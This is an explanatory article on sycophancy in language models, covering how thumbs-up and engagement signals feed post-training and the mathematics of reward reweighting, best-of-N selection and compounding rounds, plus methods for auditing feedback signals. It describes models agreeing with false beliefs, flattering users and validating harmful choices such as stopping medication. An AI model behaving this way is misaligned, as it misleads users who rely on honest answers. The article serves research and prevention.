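# Sycophancy and feedback loops: how training on praise corrupts a model's reward signal, and how to prevent it

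## What sycophancy is and how praise enters training

In artificial intelligence, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or praise its user more than truth or good judgment supports. The term applies mostly to large language models and the chat assistants built on them, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI. Developers train these assistants partly on human judgments of their replies. Some of these judgments come from users, who can click a thumbs-up or leave a heart under an answer. Because people often like agreement, training on what users like may make a model more agreeable. The model then gets more approval, which goes into the next round of training.

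*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement: validating a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Agreeing with a user who writes that Canberra is the capital of Australia is not sycophantic. Counting how often a model agrees therefore can't measure sycophancy, because someone first has to judge whether the user was right. The paper's automated grader gives each claim one of seven validity labels (among them "contested", "value-based" and "unverifiable"), then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test items, it matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

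### The forms of sycophancy

The plainest form of sycophancy is agreeing with a false claim. For example, a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the model explains why it stands out so well. A model can also drop a right answer under pushback. It gives 7 × 8 as 56, the user objects that it must be 54, and the model apologises and changes its answer. Another form is excessive praise, such as declaring a user's routine poem ready for publication. A model may also validate a bad decision, for instance by congratulating a user who has stopped taking a prescribed medicine because they feel fine.

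Researchers have studied these forms unevenly. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviour in them by whether it concerned the user's position or the user as a person, and by how open it was. Open agreement with checkable errors appeared in 44 papers and open agreement with opinions in 30. Only 12 dealt with open praise of the user's abilities or character, and 11 with open validation of the user's emotions. Only one covered unspoken praise, in which a model lowers its standards or adopts a deferential tone.

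The imbalance matters because researchers use "sycophancy" for different behaviours, and a result about one need not hold for another. Ye and colleagues point to two benchmarks that rank the same models in opposite ways. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether a model gives in to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and uncritical acceptance of the user's framing in personal advice. Both rankings can be correct. Vennemeyer and colleagues, also cited in the review, found that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise have separable representations inside a model, and that researchers can increase or decrease one without changing the other. Training a model to stand by its arithmetic may therefore not reduce its flattery.

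Experts do not agree on the boundary either. Of the 106 whom Ye and colleagues surveyed, 94.3% considered sycophancy a significant problem in current systems. But their ratings of 24 specific behaviours differed so much that the reliability of any one expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 means perfect consistency. Switching from a correct to an incorrect answer after pushback got the highest rating, while deferential language got a nearly neutral one.

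Lay readers see sycophancy as broader than false agreement. In Rehani, de Mello and colleagues' *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), 877 participants across three samples rated conversations between a user and a chatbot, and their ratings fell into three facets: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Excitement is awkward for anyone who collects ratings, because many people also want enthusiasm from an assistant.

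### How a chat model is trained after pretraining

Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts a language model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but does not yet work well as an assistant. The remaining training is called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage for ChatGPT as training on example replies, followed by reinforcement learning on several reward signals.

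In the example stage, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate good replies written by people or existing models. Imitation is limited by the examples, so the developer also collects comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt with two replies and picks the better one.

People cannot rate every reply that a model produces in training. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts the human judgment and puts a number on any reply. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, used for the social chatbots on Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Write r(x, y) for the score of reply y to conversation x. The probability that a rater chooses reply A over reply B is then

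P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))).

Equal scores give even odds, a lead of one point gives a 73% chance and a lead of two points 88%. Training moves the scores until these predictions fit the choices that raters actually made. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. If raters pick the more agreeable reply more often than its accuracy warrants, the best-fitting scores will include a bonus for agreeableness. (Clicks come without a pair to compare, so for those Nie and colleagues trained classifiers that estimate the probability of a thumbs-up, a heart or a further message from the user.)

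Reinforcement learning then puts the score to work. At this stage it helps to see the chat model as a policy, a rule π that gives each possible reply to a prompt a probability. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Left to run, this process finds replies unlike anything the raters saw, where the reward model's scores mean little. Developers therefore add a limit on drift, and the policy maximises

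average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref).

Here π_ref is a reference version of the model, usually the one from which reinforcement learning started. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the new policy's replies. It is zero if the two versions behave identically and grows as their behaviour diverges. The constant β sets how heavily training penalises this divergence. A small β means strong optimisation pressure, so training strongly favours high-reward replies.

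The penalty discourages changes towards better answers as well as changes towards flattery. It may also constrain the model less than it appears to. Nie and colleagues used a moving average of the initial model and later checkpoints (saved states from the same training) as the reference, so the reference moved as the model changed. Such a penalty limits how fast the model changes more than how far it moves from the initial model.

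Best-of-N selection is a simpler way to apply a reward model. It samples several replies to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, sampled four at a time and trained Meta's model on the highest-scoring replies. Nie and colleagues used a similar method to create new example replies, but kept the best one only if its score passed a threshold. Suppose that one reply in ten flatters the user and that the reward model always scores flattery highest. Best-of-four selection then returns a flattering reply 34% of the time, and best-of-sixteen 81%, before any change to the model itself.

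### The loop

Developers repeat post-training for a product in daily use. They release a model, collect users' conversations and reactions, train a new model on them, and release that. Nie and colleagues documented fifteen rounds of this cycle, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. In each round, they filtered the logged conversations for privacy and safety, sampled them for variety, had annotators compare and rewrite replies, and trained new reward models and then a new chat model. They tested the result in a seven-day A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. Seven of the eight public versions raised engagement, by up to 8.8% on their measure of how many users engage and up to 19.4% on their measure of how much.

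Training for each version started again from the same base model, Meta's Llama 3.1, so each version influences the next mostly through data: the conversations it helped to write and the reward models trained on them. Developers have good reasons to keep that data recent. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the annotators' choices in that month's batch but only 57.5% in December's, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When Nie and colleagues trained on prompts from the latest model's traffic instead of older traffic, engagement per active user rose by 10.6%.

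A policy can also learn habits from old conversations without being rewarded for them. In one experiment, the Meta team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because the policy imitated earlier turns in the conversation. Flattery could plausibly spread in the same way, but that is a guess.

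The published figures don't show whether the fifteen versions became more sycophantic. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, but a cheerful reply may be honest, and the main quality metrics that Nie and colleagues list don't include one for inappropriate agreement.

Approval can also steer a model after training. OpenAI described running A/B tests on candidate models before a launch and comparing thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If a company builds several candidates and ships the one users like best, it is doing best-of-N selection on whole models, and removing thumbs data from the reward would not stop that selection.

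### Four sources of signal

Paid raters work to written guidelines, and the developer can train them, check them against one another and discard careless work. Meta's social chatbots took their main reward from trained annotators for this reason. This control does not remove the bias towards agreement, but the size of the bias depends on who rates and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied their grader to three public sets of human comparisons. For each set, they calculated how much more likely the chosen reply was to be more validating than its rival than to be less validating. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a set from crowdworkers who played the part of users, 8.6 in votes by real users of Chatbot Arena (a public site for comparing models) and 1.5 in a set from annotators in five countries, collected to study diverse values. Where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal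 claim, the Chatbot Arena figure rose to 23.4 points, while annotators in the five-country set chose the less validating reply slightly more often.

Many teams now replace some of the raters with an automated judge, a language model that grades replies against a written rubric. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many new projects do this because human comparisons are expensive and difficult to gather. An automated judge is not necessarily neutral, however. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on rubrics that either stressed or suppressed values likely to bias a judge, such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the rubrics that stressed these values. The effect is modest, and the researchers chose the values because they were likely to produce it.

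User approval signals, such as thumbs and hearts, take almost no effort to give and come from the people the product is for. But they provide limited information. Han and colleagues found a heart on roughly one in a thousand of Meta AI's messages, and a click records how the user felt about the reply at that moment, usually before they could have found out whether the advice was any good.

Engagement signals measure use instead of opinion. They include whether the user writes again within ten minutes, how long a conversation runs, and whether the person comes back. Han and colleagues counted a user as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14 after their first day, and found that people who gave more hearts on the first day were somewhat more likely to return. So approval and engagement are not independent signals, and both can reward a reply that is pleasant but wrong.

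Outcomes outside the conversation are another kind of evidence. For example, a program may pass its tests, or a tribunal may grant an appeal that the model helped draft. The user's mood does not change these results. This evidence is strongest when someone other than the model or the flattered user has confirmed the outcome. But outcomes can take a long time to arrive, and much of what people discuss with a chatbot, such as a quarrel with a sister, produces no outcome of this kind.

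### What developers disclose about user ratings

Meta has published the most on this. In one trial, Han and colleagues trained directly on heart reactions. Nie and colleagues later decided not to use predicted clicks as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, because they judged the signal too easy to exploit. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where pleasantries and flattery cluster. The team kept the predictions of thumbs-up and of continued conversation as additional scores for ranking candidate replies.

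OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to ChatGPT because it was excessively flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, written after the withdrawal, the company acknowledged using thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to shape behaviour. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction but did not explain how it would measure that. According to its current data rules, in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user rates a reply, even if that user has opted out of training. A companion article, *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, names users, human trainers and researchers as sources of data but describes no reward signals.

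Anthropic's position is similar but less detailed. Its *Is my data used for model training?* states that when a user clicks either thumb, the company may store the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions paid preference selection in its section on crowd workers, but neither that section nor the one on training data mentions user ratings. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose in any of these documents how much a thumbs-up counts relative to the other rewards.

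## Why optimising for approval increases agreement

A thumbs-up changes the model only when training pushes the policy towards higher scores, however much weight the developer gives it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed that push mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They first took the reward as given, leaving aside how raters' biases shape it, and worked out which replies become more common as a developer optimises harder for it.

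In one test prompt from Shapira and colleagues, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. A reply that endorses the user's false belief is scored A = 1, and a reply that corrects it by explaining that muscle does not turn into fat is scored A = 0. Shapira and colleagues define a policy's sycophancy as the probability that A = 1, averaged over prompts in which the user has revealed a false belief. This measure excludes flattery of the user's work, validation of their feelings, and mistakes the model would make without any hint from the user. The main theorem covers any behaviour that someone can score on a reply, including excessive praise.

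### The reweighting formula

In the training objective given earlier, β was the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. From here on, β is the inverse of that weight, following Shapira and colleagues, so a large β means a weak penalty and strong optimisation pressure.

Suppose that training could set the probability of every possible reply freely. The best policy would then be

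π_new(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here π_base is the model before optimisation and r(x, y) is the reward for reply y to prompt x. Z(x) is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Optimisation therefore multiplies each reply's probability by a factor that depends only on its score. With β = 1, a one-point lead in score multiplies the ratio of the higher-scoring reply's probability to the other's by 2.7, and a two-point lead multiplies it by 7.4.

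The proof that no other policy does better takes two steps. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives r = (1/β) × (log(π_new / π_base) + log Z). Substituting this into the objective, for any policy π whatever, gives

average reward − (1/β) KL(π, π_base) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π, π_new).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero if π equals π_new and negative otherwise, so π_new is the unique optimum.

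Under this formula, no reward can produce a reply that the base model never gives, whether that reply agrees with a false belief or corrects it, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero. Reflection, the company behind the Beam model, ran into this limit in practice when it wanted to reward Beam for declining to answer questions beyond its knowledge and found that the model hardly ever declined. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the team therefore trained Beam on examples first, two thirds of them refusals to guess, so that reinforcement learning would have refusals to reward.

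### A worked example

Suppose that 30% of the base model's replies to the muscle question agree with the user. All the agreeing replies get the same reward, all the corrections get a single lower reward, and β times the gap between the two rewards is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^0.5, or 1.65. The odds rise from 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43 to 0.71, which is a probability of 41%.

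If the corrections score higher by the same amount, the odds fall by the same factor and agreement drops from 30% to 21%. The algorithm is the same in both cases. Optimisation doesn't favour flattery in itself, and it will reduce agreement if the reward is reliably higher for corrections.

The bias behind a figure of 0.5 can be small. At β = 1 the reward gap has to be 0.5, and under the Bradley–Terry formula this corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing reply over the correction 62% of the time. At β = 10 a gap of 0.05 has the same effect, and raters produce that gap by choosing the agreeing reply 51% of the time. Few people reading through the comparisons would notice such a preference. (Shapira and colleagues ran their own calculations for values of β from 1 to 100.)

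### The covariance theorem

Real replies differ in more than whether they agree. Some corrections are clear and kind, others are curt, and the reward model scores them differently. The general result allows for any spread of scores. Let g be a number that measures some behaviour in a reply. Then

new average of g − old average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z.

Cov is the covariance over the base model's replies, which is positive if replies with more of the behaviour tend to have larger values of e^(βr). The result follows from the reweighting formula, which gives the new average of g as the old average of the product g × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g leaves the covariance divided by Z. So the behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is over-represented among high-reward replies, with e^(βr) determining how much the highest rewards count.

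For agreement, g is simply A, which is either 1 or 0. Let p be the share of the base model's replies that agree, m₁ the average of e^(βr) among the agreeing replies, and m₀ the same average among the corrections. The theorem becomes

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

An equivalent and often handier form is that optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁ / m₀. In the worked example this ratio is 1.65. It would also be 1.65 if the scores within each group varied, provided that the two groups had the same spread and differed only by a constant shift. (An agreement penalty works by bringing the ratio back down to one.)

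Under weak pressure the exponential is close to a straight line, e^(βr) ≈ 1 + βr, and the result reduces to something a developer can measure with little effort:

change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward gap.

The reward gap is the average reward of agreeing replies minus that of corrections. In the worked example, the approximation predicts a rise of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 10.5 percentage points, and the exact rise is 11.4. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the covariance between agreement and reward is positive on average over a set of prompts, then sycophancy on that set rises for every β below some threshold. They give no value for the threshold because it depends on the rewards.

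A team that averages reward gaps across prompts without weighting them by p(1 − p) can get the direction of the change in sycophancy wrong. Suppose a model agrees half the time on one question, where agreement scores one point higher, and only 2% of the time on another, where correction scores two points higher. The plain average of the two gaps is −0.5, which suggests that training would favour correction. But with the weights, the first question contributes 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 and the second contributes 0.0196 × (−2), or about −0.04, so weak optimisation would make this model more sycophantic overall.

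### Best-of-N selection

The matching theorem for best-of-N uses ranks instead of scores. Let U(y) be the reward quantile of a reply, meaning the share of the base model's replies that score no higher. Picking the highest-scoring of N samples multiplies the probability of each reply by N × U(y)^(N−1), and

new average of g − old average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

The factor arises because a given sample wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability U^(N−1), and any of the N samples can be the winner. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the same factor separately. With N = 8, a reply of median score becomes a sixteenth as probable as before, while the best replies become eight times as probable. Replies below roughly the 74th percentile become less probable.

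In the worked example, best-of-8 returns a correction only if all eight samples are corrections. This happens with probability 0.7^8, or about 6%, so agreement jumps from 30% to 94%. (The theorem itself assumes that no two replies tie for the top score. Tiny differences within each group satisfy that condition without changing the answer.)

The difference between 41% and 94% comes mostly from how strongly each method optimises for approval, which can be compared by KL divergence from the base model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives log N − (N − 1)/N as an upper limit on this divergence for best-of-N, or 1.20 for N = 8. In the worked example, the actual divergence is 0.93 for best-of-8 and 0.03 for the single round of reweighting. To reach 94% by reweighting, β times the gap would have to be 3.6 instead of 0.5.

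The 94% figure also assumes that every agreeing reply scores higher than every correction. Best-of-8 uses only the ranking, so a lead of a thousandth of a point would give the same figure as a lead of ten points. Suppose the rewards in each group are instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and the agreeing group's average is half a point higher. Many corrections then score higher than many agreeing replies, and best-of-8 returns an agreeing reply only about 46% of the time. One round of reweighting with β = 1 still gives 41%. Variation in other qualities, such as clarity or detail, therefore weakens the effect of best-of-N on agreement but doesn't remove it.

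Best-of-N can serve as a low-compute preview of what reinforcement learning would do with a given reward, but the two methods are not interchangeable. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that, for a fixed N, best-of-N is not guaranteed in general to come close to the reweighted policy; in the paper's plotted example, it did so only at about N = 50. The soft variant picks among the N candidates at random, with odds that grow exponentially with the reward. Its distance from the reweighted policy shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so it is a better preview.

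Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction with best-of-N sampling. They took factual questions that came with a user's mistaken hint or challenge, and used a public reward model to score replies that agreed with the user and replies that corrected the mistake. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled N replies to each question from a different model, a version of Llama 3 trained only on example replies, and used the same reward model to pick the best one. As N grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on questions where agreeing replies had scored higher on average, and less often on questions where correcting replies had.

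A rise and a fall of this kind are partly a result of the test's design, because the same reward model both sorted the questions and selected the replies. But the researchers had measured the gap on replies that other models were instructed to write, either to support the user's view or to put accuracy first, and it still predicted what happened to replies that the Llama model produced on its own. This suggests that a developer can estimate the direction of drift before training. The instructions may also have changed the tone of the replies, so some of the measured gap could reflect a preference for an encouraging style.

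In the same paper, a version of the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the original over the full set of questions. This is weaker evidence because it rests on one pair of models. The result fits the theory even though most questions had a negative gap, because each question's weight depends on the size of its gap and how undecided the model was.

### Repeated rounds

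Modern post-training takes many rounds, as Lambert describes in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026), so a shift from 30% to 41% can compound. The table below shows the reweighting formula's results if each round starts from the previous round's model and β times the gap keeps an absolute value of 0.5.

| Round | Agreement scores higher, start at 30% | Correction scores higher, start at 30% | Agreement scores higher, start at 1% |
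|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 41% | 21% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 54% | 14% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 66% | 9% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 76% | 5% | 6.9% |

Each round multiplies the odds by e^0.5, so four rounds multiply them by e^2, or about 7.4. A single round with β four times as large would have the same effect. The drift penalty does not prevent this because each round measures drift from the previous round's model. No round adds more than 13 percentage points, so a team that compares each release only with the one before could approve all four.

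This compounding is only an illustration. Shapira and colleagues do not prove a theorem about repeated rounds. The illustration assumes that the gap never changes, which is unlikely in a real product. Users may tire of flattery and stop rewarding it, or a model may learn kinds of flattery that they like better. If each version instead starts from the same base model, as Meta's social chatbots did, an unchanged reward and unchanged example data would give 41% every time. Agreement could then grow only through the data, for example if a new reward model trained on recent ratings had a larger gap.

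### Models that are sure of the answer

In the last column of the table, the model starts out agreeing with the false belief only 1% of the time, and one round adds 0.6 percentage points. The increase is small because of the factor p(1 − p), which is largest when the model is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same answer. If a model almost always answers that 7 × 8 is 56, it produces few replies agreeing with a user who says otherwise, so the reward has little to reinforce. The same reward gap increases agreement most on questions where the model's answers vary, such as whether a business plan is sound, and these are also the questions where the user is least able to spot a bad answer.

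A confident model drifts toward agreement more slowly, but it still drifts. Each round multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.65, whatever their starting value, so ten rounds at that rate would raise agreement from 1% to 60%.

Actual reinforcement learning is probably slower than that when a behaviour is rare. Beam's developers used a method similar to GRPO, which samples a group of replies to one prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If a behaviour appears in only 1% of the samples, few of them can push the policy towards it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* derives the resulting speed. Let L be the log-odds of the behaviour, p its current share, and s its advantage in reward, in standard deviations. Then

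dL/dt ≈ 2κη × s × p(1 − p),

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. In the ideal formula, each round adds the same 0.5 to the log-odds at any p. In this one, the log-odds themselves move about 21 times more slowly at a share of 1% than at 30%. Rare flattery would have more time to be noticed, though it would speed up as it spread.

Reflection has checked this approach on real training. The team estimated the constant from one completed run and used a companion equation to predict reward gains in 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based only on the best result the model could reach in several attempts. The equation for behaviours also predicted, from measurements taken before training, whether misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different rewards. The misbehaviours named in the report are template-heavy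 replies and unnecessary formatting, so the forecasts may not be as good for sycophancy. But they do support the claim that a behaviour's starting share and reward advantage largely predict how it will change.

### Rare replies with very high scores

Under strong optimisation pressure, agreement can become less common even when agreeing replies have a higher average reward. The exponential gives so much weight to high scores that a few exceptional replies may outweigh all the others. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing reply has a reward of 1, while most corrections have a reward of 0 and a few have a very high one. If one correction in a hundred scores 5, agreement is still ahead by 0.95 points on average. Starting from 30%, the share of agreeing replies rises to 39% at β = 0.5 but only to 32% at β = 1, and it falls to 9% at β = 1.5 because the rare high-scoring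 corrections outweigh the other replies.

The reverse case, in which a few agreeing replies get extreme scores, is the dangerous one for sycophancy. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 1% score 5. Corrections now score higher on average, so weak pressure cuts agreement from 30% to 22%. But agreement rises to 65% at β = 1.5 and 93% at β = 2. A reward model could plausibly behave like this if it usually scores accurate replies higher but gives an extreme score to a particular style of warm, emphatic validation that its training data hardly covered. Best-of-N has the same weakness, but only once N is large enough to find the rare reply. In this example, best-of-8 reduces agreement to about 2%, while best-of-500 raises it to 78%.

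A developer who optimises hard should therefore compare m₁ with m₀ at the β in use, or at least look at the highest-scoring replies in each group as well as the averages. Repeating the measurement during training also helps. Shapira and colleagues show that as β increases, agreement changes at a rate equal to the covariance between agreement and reward under the policy at that β, so replies that were too rare to affect the initial measurement may dominate a later one.

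### How far real training departs from the ideal

The reweighting formula describes the optimum, which real algorithms only approximate. Shapira and colleagues assume that training can adjust the replies to each prompt independently and that it reaches the optimum. Their account of where the reward comes from also assumes unlimited comparison data. Actual reward models learn from finite data and make errors that the policy can exploit, which may strengthen or weaken the predicted drift. The best-of-N theorem needs fewer assumptions because it describes the selection of a reply exactly, but it doesn't cover later training on the selected replies.

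The assumption that prompts are independent is probably the most important of these for sycophancy. A language model uses the same weights for every conversation, so training it to praise poems may also change how it responds to a wrong diagnosis or a bad investment. The formula has no term for this effect. It therefore predicts less agreement on factual questions where the reward strictly favours correction, even if the same training run rewards flattery everywhere else.

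Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team tested it across several reinforcement-learning pipelines. For sycophancy, this kind of measurement could separate the increase caused by rewarding agreement from any increase that would have happened without that reward.

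## Testing whether a feedback signal rewards flattery

Whether training makes a model agree with users more depends largely on whether the feedback signal scores agreement above correction, which a developer can measure before training. The developer takes prompts in which users state false beliefs, then uses the signal to score replies that agree with those beliefs and replies that correct them. This takes few resources compared with a training run, but it is easy to do badly because people and reward models respond to much besides agreement.

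### Building the test

The test first needs a set of prompts, each containing a belief that someone has checked and found false. Shapira and colleagues took their mistaken hints and challenges from SycophancyEval, a public test set that adds a user's opinion to ordinary factual questions. Its templates are quick to use, but they produce some unsuitable prompts. In one of the three prompts whose scores the paper plots, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue, so there is no false belief to correct. Someone should read the prompts before using them. The set should also include questions on which the model's answers vary, since training changes those most.

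The next step is to produce replies of both kinds. For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 replies with the model instructed to support the user and 64 with it instructed to put accuracy first. This produces enough agreeing replies even if the model rarely agrees unprompted. A person or an automated judge still has to check the labels, because a model told to agree may hedge, and the hedged reply can end up in the wrong group.

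The team then scores every reply and subtracts the average score for corrections from the average score for agreement. A reward model can score the replies directly. If the signal is a click, such as the hearts on which Meta trained a reward model, the team can use the classifier that predicts the click. If training adds several signals together, the team should test the weighted total, which determines what the policy learns, and also test each signal separately to find which one to change.

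In Shapira and colleagues' test, roughly 30–40% of prompts overall had a positive reward gap, and the share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, gave similar results, so choosing a larger one would not have solved the problem. But the share of prompts doesn't show how large the gaps are. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of one point, a gap estimated from 64 replies per group has a standard error of 0.18, so a gap under about a third of a point could be due to chance. A team should therefore report the size of each gap and its uncertainty, along with m₁ and m₀ at the β it plans to use.

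The effect of the instructions on style is harder to deal with, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. SycophancyEval offers a partial remedy because it includes a neutral version of each question. A team can write one reply that corrects the false belief and one that agrees with it, wording both to fit either version of the question. It can then score the pair under the neutral question and again after the user has stated the belief. Suppose the correction leads by 0.8 points under the neutral question but by only 0.3 after the user's remark. The replies are the same, so the lost half point is a reward for siding with the user. Training would still favour the correction here, but the same shift would put agreement ahead on a question where the correction's neutral lead was less than half a point.

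The procedure also works for other forms of sycophancy, but each needs its own test. For excessive praise, a team could compare how the signal rates inflated and honest assessments of the same poem.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

A team that has collected comparisons but not yet trained a reward model can estimate the gap from the raters' choices. What counts is how people choose in mixed pairs, which set an agreeing reply against a correcting one. Let P be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing reply in such a pair. Shapira and colleagues define the mixed-pair bias statistic, here under the Bradley–Terry model, as

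B = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs.

The average weights each reply by how often the model produces it. If B is positive, raters favour agreement by this measure.

The statistic is useful because, under ideal conditions, it equals the reward gap. Reward-model training minimises a penalty that, for each pair, is smallest when the predicted choice probability matches the actual one. If some set of scores can match all the probabilities, training with unlimited data finds it. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds of each choice then equal the difference between the two replies' scores. Averaging those differences over mixed pairs gives the average score of agreeing replies minus that of corrections.

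Counting the pairs that agreement wins can't replace calculating B, the average log-odds, because agreement can win most pairs while B is negative. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60%, 60% and 5% of the time in three equally common mixed pairs. Agreement wins two of the three, but the log-odds are 0.41, 0.41 and −2.94, which average −0.71, so the reward model will on average score corrections higher. An average vote share above 50% can mislead in the same way. If agreement gets 60% of the votes in nine pairs and 1% in a tenth, its average vote share is 54%, but B is −0.09.

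A negative B does not guarantee safety either. The 60%, 60% and 5% could come from three agreeing replies competing with the same correction, two of them persuasive and one absurd. If agreement starts at 30%, reweighting at β = 0.5 reduces it to 28%, but it returns to 30% at β = 1 and reaches 39% at β = 2, because strong optimisation drops the absurd reply and keeps the persuasive ones. The same percentages could also come from one agreeing reply competing with three corrections, one of them excellent. Agreement then falls from 30% to 6% at β = 1. B is −0.71 in both cases, so a team also needs to know whether the 5% came from an absurd agreeing reply or an excellent correction.

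Real preferences may not fit any set of scores. In one case that Shapira and colleagues constructed, the usual agreeing reply beats a rare correction 98% of the time, the rare correction beats the usual correction 94% of the time, and the usual correction beats the agreeing reply 64% of the time. No scores can reproduce a circle like that. B is 0.32 in this example, yet the best-fitting scores put corrections ahead by about 0.07. The paper also proves a limit on how far the two measures can diverge in the dangerous direction:

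reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices on mixed pairs, and δ is the smallest distance between any actual or predicted probability and either 0 or 1. If these probabilities all lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is three percentage points, the last term is 0.33, so the gap must be positive if B is 0.5.

Small samples can produce infinite observed log-odds, for example when all five raters choose the same reply. A common correction adds half a vote to each side, which turns a 5–0 result into log-odds of 2.4 but also pulls the log-odds of extreme pairs towards zero. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together usually makes better use of them.

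### What independent raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied raters' preferences in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset by 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the raters' choices in 71.3% of new comparisons, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

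Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. However, a rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, which at β = 10 would multiply the odds of the favoured behaviour by 11.

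The same researchers also tested sycophantic replies against corrections, using 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's preference model preferred a sycophantic reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. An audit that compares enthusiastic agreement with a one-line correction will therefore partly measure a preference for explanation. The sycophantic replies were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used another preference model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. The figures are therefore relevant to heavy optimisation but not typical of everyday replies.

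Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each sycophantic reply with one that explained the correction. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The workers were not the users who held the false beliefs, so they had no reason to be flattered by agreement. Some may not have known the answer. In that case, they preferred agreement more from ignorance than from a liking for flattery, and adding equally uninformed raters wouldn't help.

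Optimising against Claude 2's preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N selection made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during reinforcement learning, the model repeated such mistakes more often, and its feedback became more biased towards work the user liked. The models are long out of date, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest. The mixed result is still a reason to test several forms of sycophancy and to repeat the test under the training method the team will use.

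### People who rate answers to their own questions

Unlike a crowdworker, a user who clicks a thumbs-up asked the question, may hold the false belief, and may have something at stake in the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this worsens the bias towards agreement. They distinguish two reasons for the bias. A rater may find a supportive answer kinder without believing it, or may share the user's misconception and pick the answer that looks right. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the replies, which they call author-coupled labelling.

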